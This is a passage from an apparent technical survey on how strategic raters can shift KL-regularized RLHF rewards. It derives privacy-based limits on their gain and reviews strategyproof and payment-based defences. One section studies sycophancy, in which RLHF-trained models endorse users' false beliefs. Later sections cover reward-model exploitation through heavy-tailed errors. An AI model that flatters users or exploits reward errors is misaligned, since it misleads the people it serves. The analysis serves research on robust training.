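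Unequal reference probabilities move the threshold at any positive β. The favorite reaches half of the two responses' combined probability when δ equals the honest gap plus β times the log of the reference odds against it. Reference odds of 99 to 1 against the favorite add 4.6β to this threshold, which is 4.6 points at β = 1 but only 0.46 points at β = 0.1. A reference model that gives the favorite a low probability is a strong defense against manipulation when regularization is strong, but it protects less as β falls.

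If the favorite already leads by one point, a half-point shift adds 8.7 percentage points at β = 1. The gain peaks at 9.0 percentage points near β = 0.8. At β = 0.1 it is about 0.005 percentage points, because the honest policy already chooses the favorite almost every time.

A rater who misreports on many prompts faces gaps of different sizes. Suppose the favorite's honest deficit is spread evenly between −5 and 5 points across prompts, reference probabilities are equal, and misreporting adds half a point each time. The favorite's probability then rises by an average of 4.9 percentage points at β = 1 and 5.0 at β = 0.1. Weakening the regularization barely changes this average, but it concentrates the gain on the 5% of prompts where the favorite trails by less than half a point, and there the manipulation almost completely decides the outcome. Weaker regularization does raise the average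 if honest opinion is nearly balanced on most prompts, and lowers it if most gaps are larger than the amount misreporting adds.

The effect of misreporting can even reverse as regularization weakens, if the reward model spreads a shift in reward unevenly across answers. Suppose honest ratings give all answers equal reward, and 20% of answers recommend trams, 79% ordinary buses and 1% trolleybuses. Misreporting raises the reward for tram answers by half a point, but the reward model overgeneralizes and raises the reward for trolleybus answers by a full point. The tram's share increases to 29% at β = 1 and 52% at β = 0.2, then drops to 12% at β = 0.1, below where it started, because most answers now recommend trolleybuses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a similar counterexample, in which a rare group of very high-reward responses has little influence under strong regularization but dominates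 under weak regularization. A manipulator who tests a lie against a strongly regularized model could therefore be wrong about its effect on a weakly regularized one.

### The loss to the honest objective

The developer would have liked to maximize J, the training objective computed with honest rewards. For any policy q, J(q) equals a constant minus β KL(q ‖ π), so training on shifted rewards costs

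J(π) − J(π′) = β KL(π′ ‖ π).

Substituting the tilted policy into the divergence gives the loss in terms of the shift:

β KL(π′ ‖ π) = E_π′[δ] − β log E_π[exp(δ/β)].

For small shifts, the first term is about E_π[δ] + Var_π(δ)/β and the second about E_π[δ] + Var_π(δ)/(2β). Their difference leaves

loss ≈ Var_π(δ)/(2β).

The rater's gain is proportional to the size of the shift, while the loss in J is proportional to its square. A rater who halves a small lie therefore keeps about half the gain and causes about a quarter of the loss. J is flat at the honest policy, which maximizes it, so a small shift in any direction barely lowers J. The same shift can still raise the rater's own utility in proportion to its size, because the honest policy usually doesn't maximize that utility.

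In the two-response example at β = 1, let the rater value the favorite one point more than the other response.

| Shift δ | Rater's gain | Loss to the honest objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.109 | 0.028 |
| 1.5 | 0.354 | 0.273 |

The smallest lie gains the rater 20 times what it costs the objective, and the largest only 1.3 times.

The same curvature helps when errors in the reward are accidental. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn to imitate an expert by training against a learned reward. It combines a KL penalty on the policy with a quadratic penalty on the reward, and proves that the agent's shortfall after K practice episodes shrinks in proportion to 1/K, faster than the usual guarantee of 1/√K. The KL penalty produces the policy side of this improvement by turning errors in the estimated values into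 squared errors. The paper measures the shortfall by the regularized objective, as the loss formula above does.

### Why other raters can lose more

Other raters can lose a lot even when the loss in J is small. If another rater has utility v, their expected utility changes by approximately Cov_π(v, δ)/β. This is the same expression as for the manipulator, so it is also proportional to the shift. A rater whose preferences are exactly opposite to the manipulator's loses as much as the manipulator gains.

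The raters as a group can also lose at this rate. In the two-response example with a half-point shift at β = 1, the favorite's honest reward is one point lower than the other response's. The manipulation moves 10.9% of the answers to the favorite, so raters who wanted the better answer lose it in that share of cases, and the expected honest reward falls by 0.109. The objective falls by only 0.028, because the manipulated policy is closer to the reference policy and its KL penalty is 0.081 lower. To first order, the drop in reward and the drop in penalty cancel whenever π maximizes J. But the lower penalty benefits people only to the extent that staying close to the reference policy protects something they care about, such as fluent text.

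In the cable-car example, by contrast, the whole loss of 0.21 at β = 0.1 comes from the higher KL penalty. Honest raters as a group were indifferent between the options, so the shift leaves expected honest reward unchanged. Individual raters who dislike cable cars still lose, but if the honest reward is the average of all raters' utilities, their total loss equals the others' total gain.

In an example from Sun and colleagues, one of two groups reports a polarized reward and obtains a model that it prefers, while the regularized sum of the groups' true rewards declines. Large shifts can do substantial damage. At β = 0.1, the shift of 1.5 points lowers the honest objective by 0.99, nearly the entire gap between the two responses. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under an existing method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, a single strategic labeler can make the learned policy almost arbitrarily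 bad. This is a worst case for one algorithm, but it shows that there is no general guarantee that a lie that benefits one rater does little harm to the others.

### Sycophancy as an unplanned shift

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's belief even when the belief is false. If raters favor agreeable answers slightly more than accuracy warrants, their bias adds an unintended δ that favors agreement, and optimization can amplify it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* works out when this amplification happens. The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here.

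Under strong regularization, training makes the model more sycophantic if answers that endorse the user's false belief have a higher average reward than answers that correct it. The paper traces this gap in average reward to the raters. When their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the gap equals the average log-odds that they prefer an endorsing answer to a correcting one.

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose all corrections have the same reward, nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 70% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only once in 3,000 comparisons. Agreeing answers then win 63% of comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning are −0.04, so an extremely strong penalty would leave the model slightly less sycophantic than before. With a weaker penalty of β = 1, the exponential weights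 favor the ordinary agreeing answers enough for agreement to increase. The average reward gap reliably predicts whether agreement will rise or fall only when β is large compared with the spread of rewards.

A balanced pool of raters can cancel out partisan manipulation, but it does not remove agreement bias. Lies from a tram enthusiast and a bus enthusiast push the same rewards in opposite directions. A preference for agreement favors trams when the user likes trams and buses when the user likes buses.

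To see how common such gaps are, the researchers took questions from standard factual tests and either added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure," or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to correct the error, then scored them with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. With all three reward models, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

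They then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimization. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-n selection to a separate model's answers. As n increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less sycophantic where it favored correction. The gap had been measured on a different model's answers, so the prediction carried over from one set of answers to another. The test does not show whether it would carry over to another reward model, because the same reward model was used both to measure the gap and to select the answers.

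There is less evidence from actual training. An open Llama-3 model trained with PPO was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts than the supervised model it started from. But both models already existed, and a single before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of a reward gap from the effects of other changes during training.

Style may also account for part of the measured gap. The two sets of instructions could produce answers that differ in warmth, confidence or length, and reward models may favor those traits regardless of agreement. The researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since people who hold a false belief are likely to prefer answers that share it.

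## Limits on the gain under strong regularization

Calculating a manipulator's gain exactly requires the honest policy, the rater's utility and the reward shift for every response, and a developer rarely has all three. But β and the range of the shift, R, are enough to calculate an upper limit on any rater's gain. The limit comes from privacy research, where researchers used the formula for the optimal policy years before anyone trained a language model on human ratings.

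### The same formula in privacy research

McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, studied auctions in which bidders may lie about what they would pay. Their exponential mechanism picks an outcome at random but strongly favors outcomes with a high score. Huang and Kannan (2012), in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, write its general form as

P(y) ∝ μ(y) × exp(εQ(y)/(2Δ)),

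where ∝ means that the probabilities still need rescaling to add up to one. Q(y) is the score of outcome y, which depends on the participants' reports, and Δ is the most by which one participant can change any score. A base distribution μ gives the probabilities before the scores count, and ε controls how much the scores count.

Most applications of the exponential mechanism use a uniform base distribution μ. Replacing μ with the reference policy and the score Q with the reward, and setting β = 2Δ/ε, gives the formula for the optimal policy. Zhang and colleagues base their analysis of RLHF on this match. Huang and Kannan also prove that, for Δ = 1, the mechanism maximizes the expected score minus 2/ε times the KL divergence from the base distribution. A developer who reaches the optimum of the KL-regularized objective and samples a response is therefore running the exponential mechanism.

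Huang and Kannan take their proof from statistical physics, where the same distribution describes how particles spread over energy levels. The temperature corresponds to β. At a low temperature, nearly all particles occupy the lowest level, just as a small β concentrates the policy on the highest reward.

### Differential privacy and the incentive to lie

Differential privacy limits how much an output can reveal about any one entry in the data behind it. A randomized procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one entry and any set S of outputs,

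P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ exp(ε) × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

With ε = 0.1, changing one entry can raise the probability of any result by at most 10.5% of its previous value, so someone who sees the output can learn very little about that entry.

To apply the definition to a language model, suppose that changing one entry moves the reward of each response by at most Δr, up or down. The factor exp(r(y)/β) in the policy formula then grows by a factor of at most exp(Δr/β). The sum Z, by which the formula divides, shrinks by a factor of at most exp(Δr/β). Together they give

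π′(y) ≤ exp(2Δr/β) × π(y).

Exchanging the two policies in the same argument gives the matching lower limit. Summing the inequality over the responses in a set S extends it to S, so a single sampled response is 2Δr/β-differentially private. Zhang and colleagues prove this for any reference policy.

A rater also gains little from lying when ε is small. Every response is at least exp(−ε) times as likely under the honest policy as under the manipulated one. If the rater's utility ranges from 0 to 1, honest ratings therefore give at least exp(−ε) times the expected utility of the best lie. Lying raises expected utility by at most 1 − exp(−ε), which is less than ε.

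*Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014), a set of University of Pennsylvania course notes, defines approximate truthfulness to mean that no participant can gain more than a small amount by misreporting, whatever the others report. McSherry and Talwar point out that the guarantee holds for arbitrary utility functions and extends to coalitions. If several raters lie together, the range of their combined shift and their combined ε are each at most the sum of the individual values.

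However, strong regularization also gives raters little reason to answer truthfully. Under a very large β, honest and false ratings lead to nearly the same model, so a rater who is careless or wants to hide their views loses almost nothing by lying. One remedy is to use the exponential mechanism most of the time and, with a small probability, a second mechanism, absent from ordinary RLHF, that penalizes lying. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2010) obtains exact truthfulness this way when each participant's utility depends only on their own information and the outcome, but the objective then falls short of its optimum by an amount on the order of one over the square root of the number of participants.

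### A sharper limit

The privacy argument does not use all the available information. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the policy unchanged, so one can center the shift between −R/2 and R/2, which gives Δr = R/2 and ε = R/β. Even then, the argument uses separate worst-case bounds for the numerator and Z, although the same shift determines both.

Keep the rater's utility u between 0 and 1, and let m be its average under the honest policy and m′ its average under the manipulated policy. The tilting formula gives

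m′/(1 − m′) = E_π[u exp(δ/β)] / E_π[(1 − u) exp(δ/β)].

The largest value of exp(δ/β) is exp(R/β) times the smallest. Putting the largest value in the numerator and the smallest in the denominator can only increase the fraction, so

m′/(1 − m′) ≤ exp(R/β) × m/(1 − m).

A shift with range R can therefore add at most R/β to the log-odds of the rater's average utility. The cable-car rater reaches this maximum because the shift raises the reward of exactly the answers that the rater values.

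To find a limit that does not depend on m, let x be the log-odds of m. The gain is at most σ(x + R/β) − σ(x). The curve σ is steepest at zero and symmetric around it, so this difference is largest when x = −R/(2β), which places the two points at equal distances from zero. The difference is then σ(R/(2β)) − σ(−R/(2β)), or tanh(R/(4β)). Returning to the original scale of utility,

gain ≤ (u_max − u_min) × tanh(R/(4β)).

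The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is close to its argument for small values and levels off at 1 for large ones. So when R is small compared with β, the limit is about R/(4β) of the utility range, a quarter of the limit from the privacy argument.

The table applies both limits to a half-point shift. The third column shows the honest average utility at which a rater could reach the sharper limit. The last column shows the actual gain of the cable-car rater, who starts at 1%. All entries except β are percentages of the utility range.

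| β | Limit from tanh(R/(4β)) | Honest average that attains it | Limit from 1 − exp(−R/β) | Cable-car rater's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 | 46.9 | 22.1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 12.4 | 43.8 | 39.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 24.5 | 37.8 | 63.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 55.5 | 22.3 | 91.8 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 84.8 | 7.6 | 99.3 | 59.0 |
| 0.05 | 98.7 | 0.7 | 99.995 | 98.6 |

The limit stays below 10% of the utility range if β is at least about 2.5 times R, or about 1.25 for a half-point shift. As β decreases, the limit for this shift passes 50% at β ≈ 0.23 and 90% at β ≈ 0.085. Slocum and colleagues describe values of β from 0.01 to 0.1 as typical. In that range the limit is between 85% and 100%, so it rules out almost no possible gain. At β = 0.1, the limit stays under 10% only if R is at most 0.04, a shift that would move a predicted win rate from 50% to 51%.

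A rater's actual gain can be far below the limit. With two responses and an honest deficit of one point, a half-point shift gains the rater only 0.7 percentage points at β = 0.1, where the limit is 85. As β falls, the limit always grows, but the actual gain can shrink.

The limit holds for any reference policy, any honest rewards and any number of responses, even if the rater knows all of them. It also applies to losses. Reversing the shift leaves R unchanged, so no other rater can lose more than the same fraction of their own utility range. If R differs between prompts, the average gain is at most the average of the limits for each prompt. However, R must be finite, which the KL penalty alone does not ensure.

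### One changed rating

The limit is useful only if a developer knows how far a rater can move the reward. Zhang and colleagues answer this for a single label. They use label privacy, a version of differential privacy in which the prompts and responses are public and only the raters' choices are protected. The two datasets compared in the definition of differential privacy then differ in just one label.

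Their reward model is linear: it describes each response by d known features and learns a weight for each. The feature vectors have length at most one and the weight vector has length at most B, so all true rewards lie between −B and B. With n comparisons, one sampled response is ε₀-label private for

ε₀ = (2 + 2 exp(2B)) × c × d/(nβ).

The constant c comes from an assumption about how well the comparisons cover the space of features. Along every direction in that space, the squared differences between the two responses in each comparison must add up to at least n/(cd) over all comparisons. If few comparisons distinguish cable cars from other transport, a single label about cable cars could have a large effect on their reward, and the guarantee would weaken or disappear.

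ε-privacy alone guarantees that R/β is at most 2ε, so the gain is at most tanh(ε/2) of the utility range. With 30,000 comparisons, 100 features, B = 1 and c = 1, ε₀ is 0.056 at β = 1, and a rater can gain at most 2.8% of the range by changing one label. At β = 0.1, the limit is 27%. Raising B to 3 increases the limit at β = 1 to 87%, because ε₀ grows exponentially with B.

A strategic rater would normally falsify more than one label. Changing labels does not affect the coverage, so the guarantee for m false labels is m times ε₀. With the numbers above and B = 1, a hundred false labels give ε = 5.6 at β = 1, and the limit on the gain exceeds 99%. These are worst-case figures, and the effect of a hundred labels among 30,000 may be far smaller. Still, the theorem offers useful protection only against a rater with a very small share of the data. The theorem also assumes that the features are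 known, whereas reward models in practice learn them.

The privacy guarantee covers one sampled response. An observer who sees more responses to the same prompt can estimate their probabilities more precisely, and Zhang and colleagues note that the guarantee weakens to Tε₀ for T responses. Methods that add noise while learning the policy avoid this problem because the policy itself is private, however often someone samples from it, but they usually perform worse.

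The limit on expected gain doesn't weaken in this way if the rater values each response separately. Every response comes from the same policy, so the average gain per response is the same after a million samples as after one. The limit can weaken if the value of a response depends on the others. Suppose a cable-car promoter needs the idea to come up at least once in 100 answers. At β = 1, the half-point shift raises the probability of this from 63.4% to 80.8%, a gain of 17.4 percentage points, which exceeds the 12.4-point limit for a single answer. For a utility that depends on all T responses together, the correct range is T × R.

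### The price of exact strategyproofness

A strategyproof RLHF method would remove the incentive to lie altogether. Kleine Buening and colleagues call a method strategyproof if no labeler can raise their expected utility by labeling according to a false reward function, whatever the other labelers report. An approximately strategyproof method limits that gain to a stated amount. The definition compares ways of choosing labels rather than individual labels, so correcting a label that came out wrong by chance does not count as manipulation.

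A small example shows that existing methods are not strategyproof. One labeler values answer a at 1/2 and answer b at 3/4. Another values a at 1/2 and b at 0. A method that maximizes total reward chooses a, because its total is 1 and b's is 3/4. The first labeler can lower their reported value of a to 0 by claiming to dislike the feature of a that the second labeler likes. The totals become 1/2 for a and 3/4 for b, so the method chooses b.

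The example has no KL penalty, but adding one to the sum of the reported rewards shows how much regularization helps. The lie shifts the reward of a by half a point. With a neutral reference policy, it raises the share of b from 43.8% to 56.2% at β = 1 and from 7.6% to 92.4% at β = 0.1. Both increases exactly equal the limit, tanh(R/(4β)) with R = 0.5, so an ordinary disagreement between two people can produce the worst case.

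A strategic labeler can harm others much more than they benefit themselves. In the worst case with one strategic labeler, everyone else values answer a highly, while answer b gives the strategic labeler only a tiny benefit ε. The labeler can just barely make b win by overstating their preference for an irrelevant feature of b as much as the rules allow. Total welfare then falls from nearly its maximum to ε, and the labeler gains only ε.

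A KL penalty would soften this outcome, because the lie leaves b barely ahead of a. With a reference policy that favors neither answer, the model would give each about half the time. If a led by one point without the lie, the lie would reduce a's share from 73% to about 50% at β = 1, and from almost 100% to about 50% at β = 0.1.

Exact strategyproofness can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, any strategyproof method can fall short of the best average welfare by at least (k − 1)/k, on a scale where the best is about one. With five labelers, that is a loss of 80%. Even unlimited data would not prevent this loss, because estimation error does not cause it.

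The proof turns every election into an RLHF problem, with voters as labelers and candidates as responses. A strategyproof training method would then yield a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule either always follows one fixed voter or chooses only between two fixed candidates. For rules that use chance, the corresponding theorem allows only random mixtures of these two types. Following one labeler fails when all the others prefer a response that this labeler ranks second, and choosing between two fixed responses fails when no labeler values either.

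### How a KL-regularized policy escapes the impossibility result

The theorem does not cover a KL-regularized policy with finite β, because such a policy is only approximately strategyproof. As β grows without limit, the policy approaches the reference policy, which is exactly strategyproof because it does not depend on the ratings. The reference policy's welfare can be as poor as the theorem implies.

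Between these extremes, a policy can combine a small incentive to lie with high welfare. Let y* be the response with the highest reward. The optimal policy scores at least as high on the regularized objective as a policy that always outputs y*, and its KL penalty cannot be negative. Its expected reward is therefore at most β log(1/π_ref(y*)) below the best possible reward. If the reference policy gives y* a probability of 1%, this gap is at most 4.6β.

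Suppose the reward is the average of 1,000 raters' reports, and each report is between 0 and 1. One rater can raise the average by up to 0.001 for some responses and lower it by up to 0.001 for others, so R is at most 0.002. At β = 0.01, this rater can gain at most 5% of their utility range, and the expected reward is within 0.046 of the best. Accepting this small incentive to lie avoids almost all of the welfare loss from an exactly strategyproof method, which could reach 99.9% in the worst case.

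The calculation depends on bounded reports. A reward model fitted to comparisons is not a simple average, and a rater whose comparisons dominate one topic can move its rewards by much more than 1/k. The calculation also requires the reference policy to give the best response a reasonable probability. If that probability were e⁻¹⁰⁰, the upper bound on the shortfall at β = 0.01 would be a full point, which is too large to be useful.

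### Replacing the average with a median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that does not rely on β. It fits a separate linear reward function to each labeler's comparisons and defines a region of plausible alternatives around each function. It then takes the median of the labelers' weights for each feature and chooses the policy that does best under the least favorable medians within those regions.

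The median is less sensitive to exaggeration than the average. Suppose five raters' true rewards for trams minus their true rewards for buses are −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The average is −0.1 and the median is −0.2, so both favor buses. If the last rater claims a difference of 3, the average rises to 0.32, which favors trams, while the median stays at −0.2.

With several features, the method relies on the strong assumption that the policy can raise or lower the average amount of each feature independently of the others. Real answers may not allow this, since more detail usually means more length, for example. Under this assumption, truthful reporting is exactly optimal if the method knows every reported weight precisely. When the weights are estimated from n comparisons per labeler, errors leave some possible gain from lying, but the limit on that gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so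 quadrupling the data halves it. The limit also depends on how well a labeler's comparisons cover all the policies that could result from a lie, not only the best one.

The policy's shortfall in welfare has two parts. With k labelers who each supply n comparisons, the first part shrinks in proportion to 1/√k as the median of the labelers approaches their average, provided that their preferences come from a common distribution. The second part is proportional to k/√n, so more labelers help only if each supplies enough comparisons. Doubling the number of labelers requires four times as much data from each to keep the second part constant.

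Adding a KL penalty to this method would again give raters an incentive to lie, because the policy would depend on the size of each median and not only on its sign. In the example, the rater at −0.2 prefers buses and could report −0.6, which would move the median to −0.6. With a neutral reference policy and β = 0.1, this would raise the share of bus answers from 88% to 99.8%. The general limit on the gain would still apply.

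### Payments that make honesty optimal

Another way around the impossibility result is to charge participants for their influence. Sun and colleagues found that without payments, groups sharing one fine-tuned model can usually gain by misreporting. The exception is a group that values all responses equally.

The researchers therefore add a charge known as an affine-maximizer payment. It is based on the other groups' total reported value minus the regularization penalty. Group i pays the amount by which this quantity is higher for the model the developer would have trained without group i's report than for the actual model.

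Subtracting this payment from the group's own value leaves

own true value + others' reported value − penalty − a term that group i cannot influence.

The first three terms are the training objective computed with group i's true reward. Training maximizes the objective for whatever reward the group reports, so a truthful report makes training maximize the group's net utility. This holds for any β because the penalty appears in both the objective and the payment.

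Suppose one department values answers that recommend cable cars at 0.5 and all other answers at 0, while the other departments are indifferent. The initial model recommends cable cars in 1% of its answers, and β = 0.1.

| Reported value | Share of cable-car answers | True value received | Payment | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.0% | 0.055 | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| 0.5 (truthful) | 60.0% | 0.300 | 0.209 | 0.091 |
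| 1 | 99.6% | 0.498 | 0.456 | 0.042 |

The payment in this case equals the increase in the KL penalty, since the other departments lose nothing. Doubling the reported value cuts the department's net utility by more than half once the payment is included. Without the payment, the department would do best to exaggerate as much as possible.

Huang and Kannan proved that suitable payments make the exponential mechanism exactly truthful for any base distribution. As β approaches zero, their scheme becomes the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which participants pay for the loss they impose on others. Sun and colleagues extend the approach to other penalties and to groups that may also lie about their size. They prove that under the KL penalty, any other payment rule that ensures truthfulness can differ from theirs only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. If payments can't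 be negative, no such rule charges less than theirs.

If errors distort each reported reward by at most e, a group of w members can gain at most 2we by misreporting its rewards. Calculating the exact payments requires an additional training run for each group, without that group's report. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The first reuses checkpoints from the main run. This needs no extra training, but the checkpoints depend on the group's report, so the incentive to report truthfully is no longer guaranteed. The second uses a shorter run without the group's report, which preserves that incentive but can produce negative payments.

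Sun and colleagues also tested the payments in their Llama-2-7B experiments. Besides harmlessness versus humor, they used summaries of Reddit posts, where one group cared about faithfulness and the other about overall quality. A group received more value when it inflated its reported size or exaggerated its preferences. But its payment also rose, and truthful reporting gave the highest net utility in every setting tested.

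These results confirm that, with real reward models, the payments can outweigh the benefit of lying, but no people decided what to report. Choosing from a fixed set of blended models also made the payments much easier to calculate than they would be after full training. The scheme suits departments that share a bill better than it suits labelers who expect to be paid for their work. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider financial incentives often impractical, so they looked for a method without them.

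### What a large β costs

Raising β requires no payments or separate reward functions, but it weakens the influence of everyone's ratings. To first order, honest ratings raise the expected reward above the reference policy's by Var_ref(r)/β, where Var_ref is the variance over the reference policy's responses. The manipulator's gain is also proportional to 1/β, so doubling a large β halves both the benefit of honest ratings and the effect of the manipulator's lie.

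The next table shows this for two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy. Honest raters prefer the first by one point, and a strategic rater reduces this lead to half a point.

| β | Points that honest ratings add to the better response | Points that the lie removes | Proportion of the improvement lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 50% |
| 2 | 12.2 | 6.0 | 49% |
| 1 | 23.1 | 10.9 | 47% |
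| 0.5 | 38.1 | 15.0 | 39% |
| 0.2 | 49.3 | 6.9 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 50.0 | 0.7 | 1% |

At β = 10, the lie changes only about one answer in 80, but that undoes half of what the model learned from the honest raters. At β = 0.1, the model learns far more from them and loses almost none of it to the lie. A large β would compare better if the honest raters were almost evenly split.

Reducing R, where possible, has a smaller downside. Collecting comparisons from more people, covering each topic more evenly and capping the number of labels per rater limit how far one person can move the reward. With β unchanged, preferences that many raters share keep their full weight.

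## Rare responses, unbounded shifts and other penalties

The limit on the manipulator's gain holds only if the range R is finite, and it rules out very little when β is low. Under the KL penalty, a response's rarity in the reference policy also does surprisingly little to keep it from being promoted.

### The price of rarity

Suppose honest ratings give every response the same reward, and a shift δ then raises one response of probability p. By the odds rule, the response becomes as likely as all others together at

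δ = β log((1 − p)/p).

| Probability under the reference policy | Shift needed at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.05 | At β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 1.4 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 69 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 230 | 23 | 11.5 | 4.6 |

A shift of 0.69 raises a predicted win rate from 50% to 67%, and a shift of 1.4 raises it to 80%. At β = 0.05, a shift of 0.69 is enough to turn a one-in-a-million response into half of the model's output. At β = 0.02, a shift of 1.4 does the same for a response with a probability of 10⁻³⁰.

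The KL penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to one half multiplies it by 500,000, but the logarithm of 500,000 is only 13.1. The divergence of the whole policy is 6.2, so the penalty at β = 0.05 is 0.31, which is less than the 0.35 increase in expected reward.

Individual texts are often this improbable. If the reference policy gives each token of a 100-token paragraph a probability of about 37%, the whole paragraph has a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴³. Making the model reproduce that paragraph word for word in half of its answers would require a shift of 100β, which is two points at β = 0.02. Training can find such an optimum only if it samples the response.

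### What the KL penalty does guarantee

The derivation of the optimal policy showed that no policy can score more than β log Z on the regularized objective. If δ alone is the reward, Z is the average of exp(δ/β) over the reference policy's responses. Applying this ceiling to the manipulated policy and moving the penalty to the other side gives

E_π′[δ] ≤ β KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) + β log E_ref[exp(δ/β)].

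The left-hand side is the average amount by which misreporting inflates the rewards of the trained model's responses. A developer can estimate the first term on the right from the trained model's outputs. The second term depends on how the shift is spread over the reference policy's responses. In the one-in-a-million example at β = 0.05, the two terms are 0.31 and 0.035, and their sum is exactly the average inflation.

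Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that KL regularization is equivalent to hedging against an opponent who tampers with the rewards. Their β is the inverse of the one used here. The opponent sees the policy π and subtracts an amount Δ(y) from the reward of each response, subject to the condition

E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1.

These subtractions can lower the policy's average reward by at most β KL(π ‖ π_ref), by the inequality above. The choice Δ(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] lowers it by exactly that much, and it satisfies the condition because the ratio π/π_ref averages one under the reference policy. Expected reward minus the KL penalty is therefore the average reward that π would keep after the worst permitted tampering, and maximizing the regularized objective finds the policy that would keep the most.

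Under this condition, the opponent can lower some rewards only by raising others. It can lower the reward of a response with reference probability p by any amount less than β log(1/p), but approaching this limit requires raising all other rewards enormously. At β = 0.05, the limit is 0.69 for a response with a probability of one in a million and 0.035 for a response with a probability of one half.

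In the cable-car example at β = 0.1, training with a reward of 0.5 for cable-car answers and 0 for all others produces 60% cable-car answers. The worst-case opponent lowers the reward for cable-car answers by 0.41 and raises the reward for the others by 0.09. Every answer then has a reward of 0.09, so no other policy could do better.

In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) prove a more general version of this result. For any concave objective, the regularized policy is also optimal without regularization for some worst-case reward. In their formulation, an adversary chooses that reward and is penalized for changing the original one. Under entropy regularization, which is closely related to the KL penalty, the adversary's penalty grows exponentially with the size of the reductions in reward.

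A strategic rater adds δ to the rewards before training, so subtracting δ recovers the honest rewards. If δ satisfies the opponent's condition, the manipulated policy's expected honest reward is at least as high as the objective value from training. Otherwise, the guaranteed reward is lower by β log E_ref[exp(δ/β)]. This reduction always applies when a rater raises some rewards and lowers none, because that violates the condition. In the cable-car example, the reduction is 0.09, which equals the objective value, so the guaranteed honest reward is zero.

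A larger β permits more tampering but lowers the guaranteed value. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that moves around a grid to collect a prize and avoid water. Under strong regularization, the agent's policy withstood larger changes in the rewards, but its regularized objective was lower.

### Shifts with heavy tails

The correction term can be infinite, depending on β and on how fast the tail of δ falls. If δ follows a normal distribution over the reference policy's responses, with mean zero and standard deviation s, the term is s²/(2β), which is finite at every β. If the probability of a shift above t falls like exp(−at), the term is finite only when β is greater than 1/a. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that this probability falls more slowly than any exponential, the term is infinite at every β and the guarantee is vacuous.

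*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward that training maximizes as the sum of true utility and an error. It shows that if this reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If true utility is light-tailed, its average under these policies stays close to its average under the reference policy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

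The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the total probability of responses with rewards above t to c/t, scaling down all other responses to make room. The promoted responses contribute at least t × c/t = c to the average reward. The divergence is roughly

(c/t) × log[(c/t)/P_ref(reward > t)].

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises. The next table shows the divergence for c = 10 and a tail probability of t⁻³. Each policy in the table adds at least ten points to the average reward.

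| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding it under the reference policy | Under the new policy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.0024 |
| 10 million | 10⁻²¹ | 0.0001% | 0.00003 |

With a normal tail, the logarithm grows like t², so the same construction incurs a larger KL penalty as t rises. If the tail is heavy, the regularized objective has no maximum at any β, and the formula for the optimal policy does not define a policy because Z is infinite. In that case, a small measured divergence is not evidence that the reward model's errors have done little harm.

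The theorem applies to accidental errors as well as manipulation. Labels alone could hardly justify a reward of 1,000 points, which would mean preference odds of e¹⁰⁰⁰ to one. An error that large would have to come from how the reward model extrapolates to unusual text.

Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will find these policies. They think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case true utility may still improve. They are more worried about developers who cap the divergence or keep adjusting β to hold it near a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some experiments. Making an exploit more extreme then raises the reward without increasing the divergence, and based on an informal toy model, they expect true utility to end up near its starting level.

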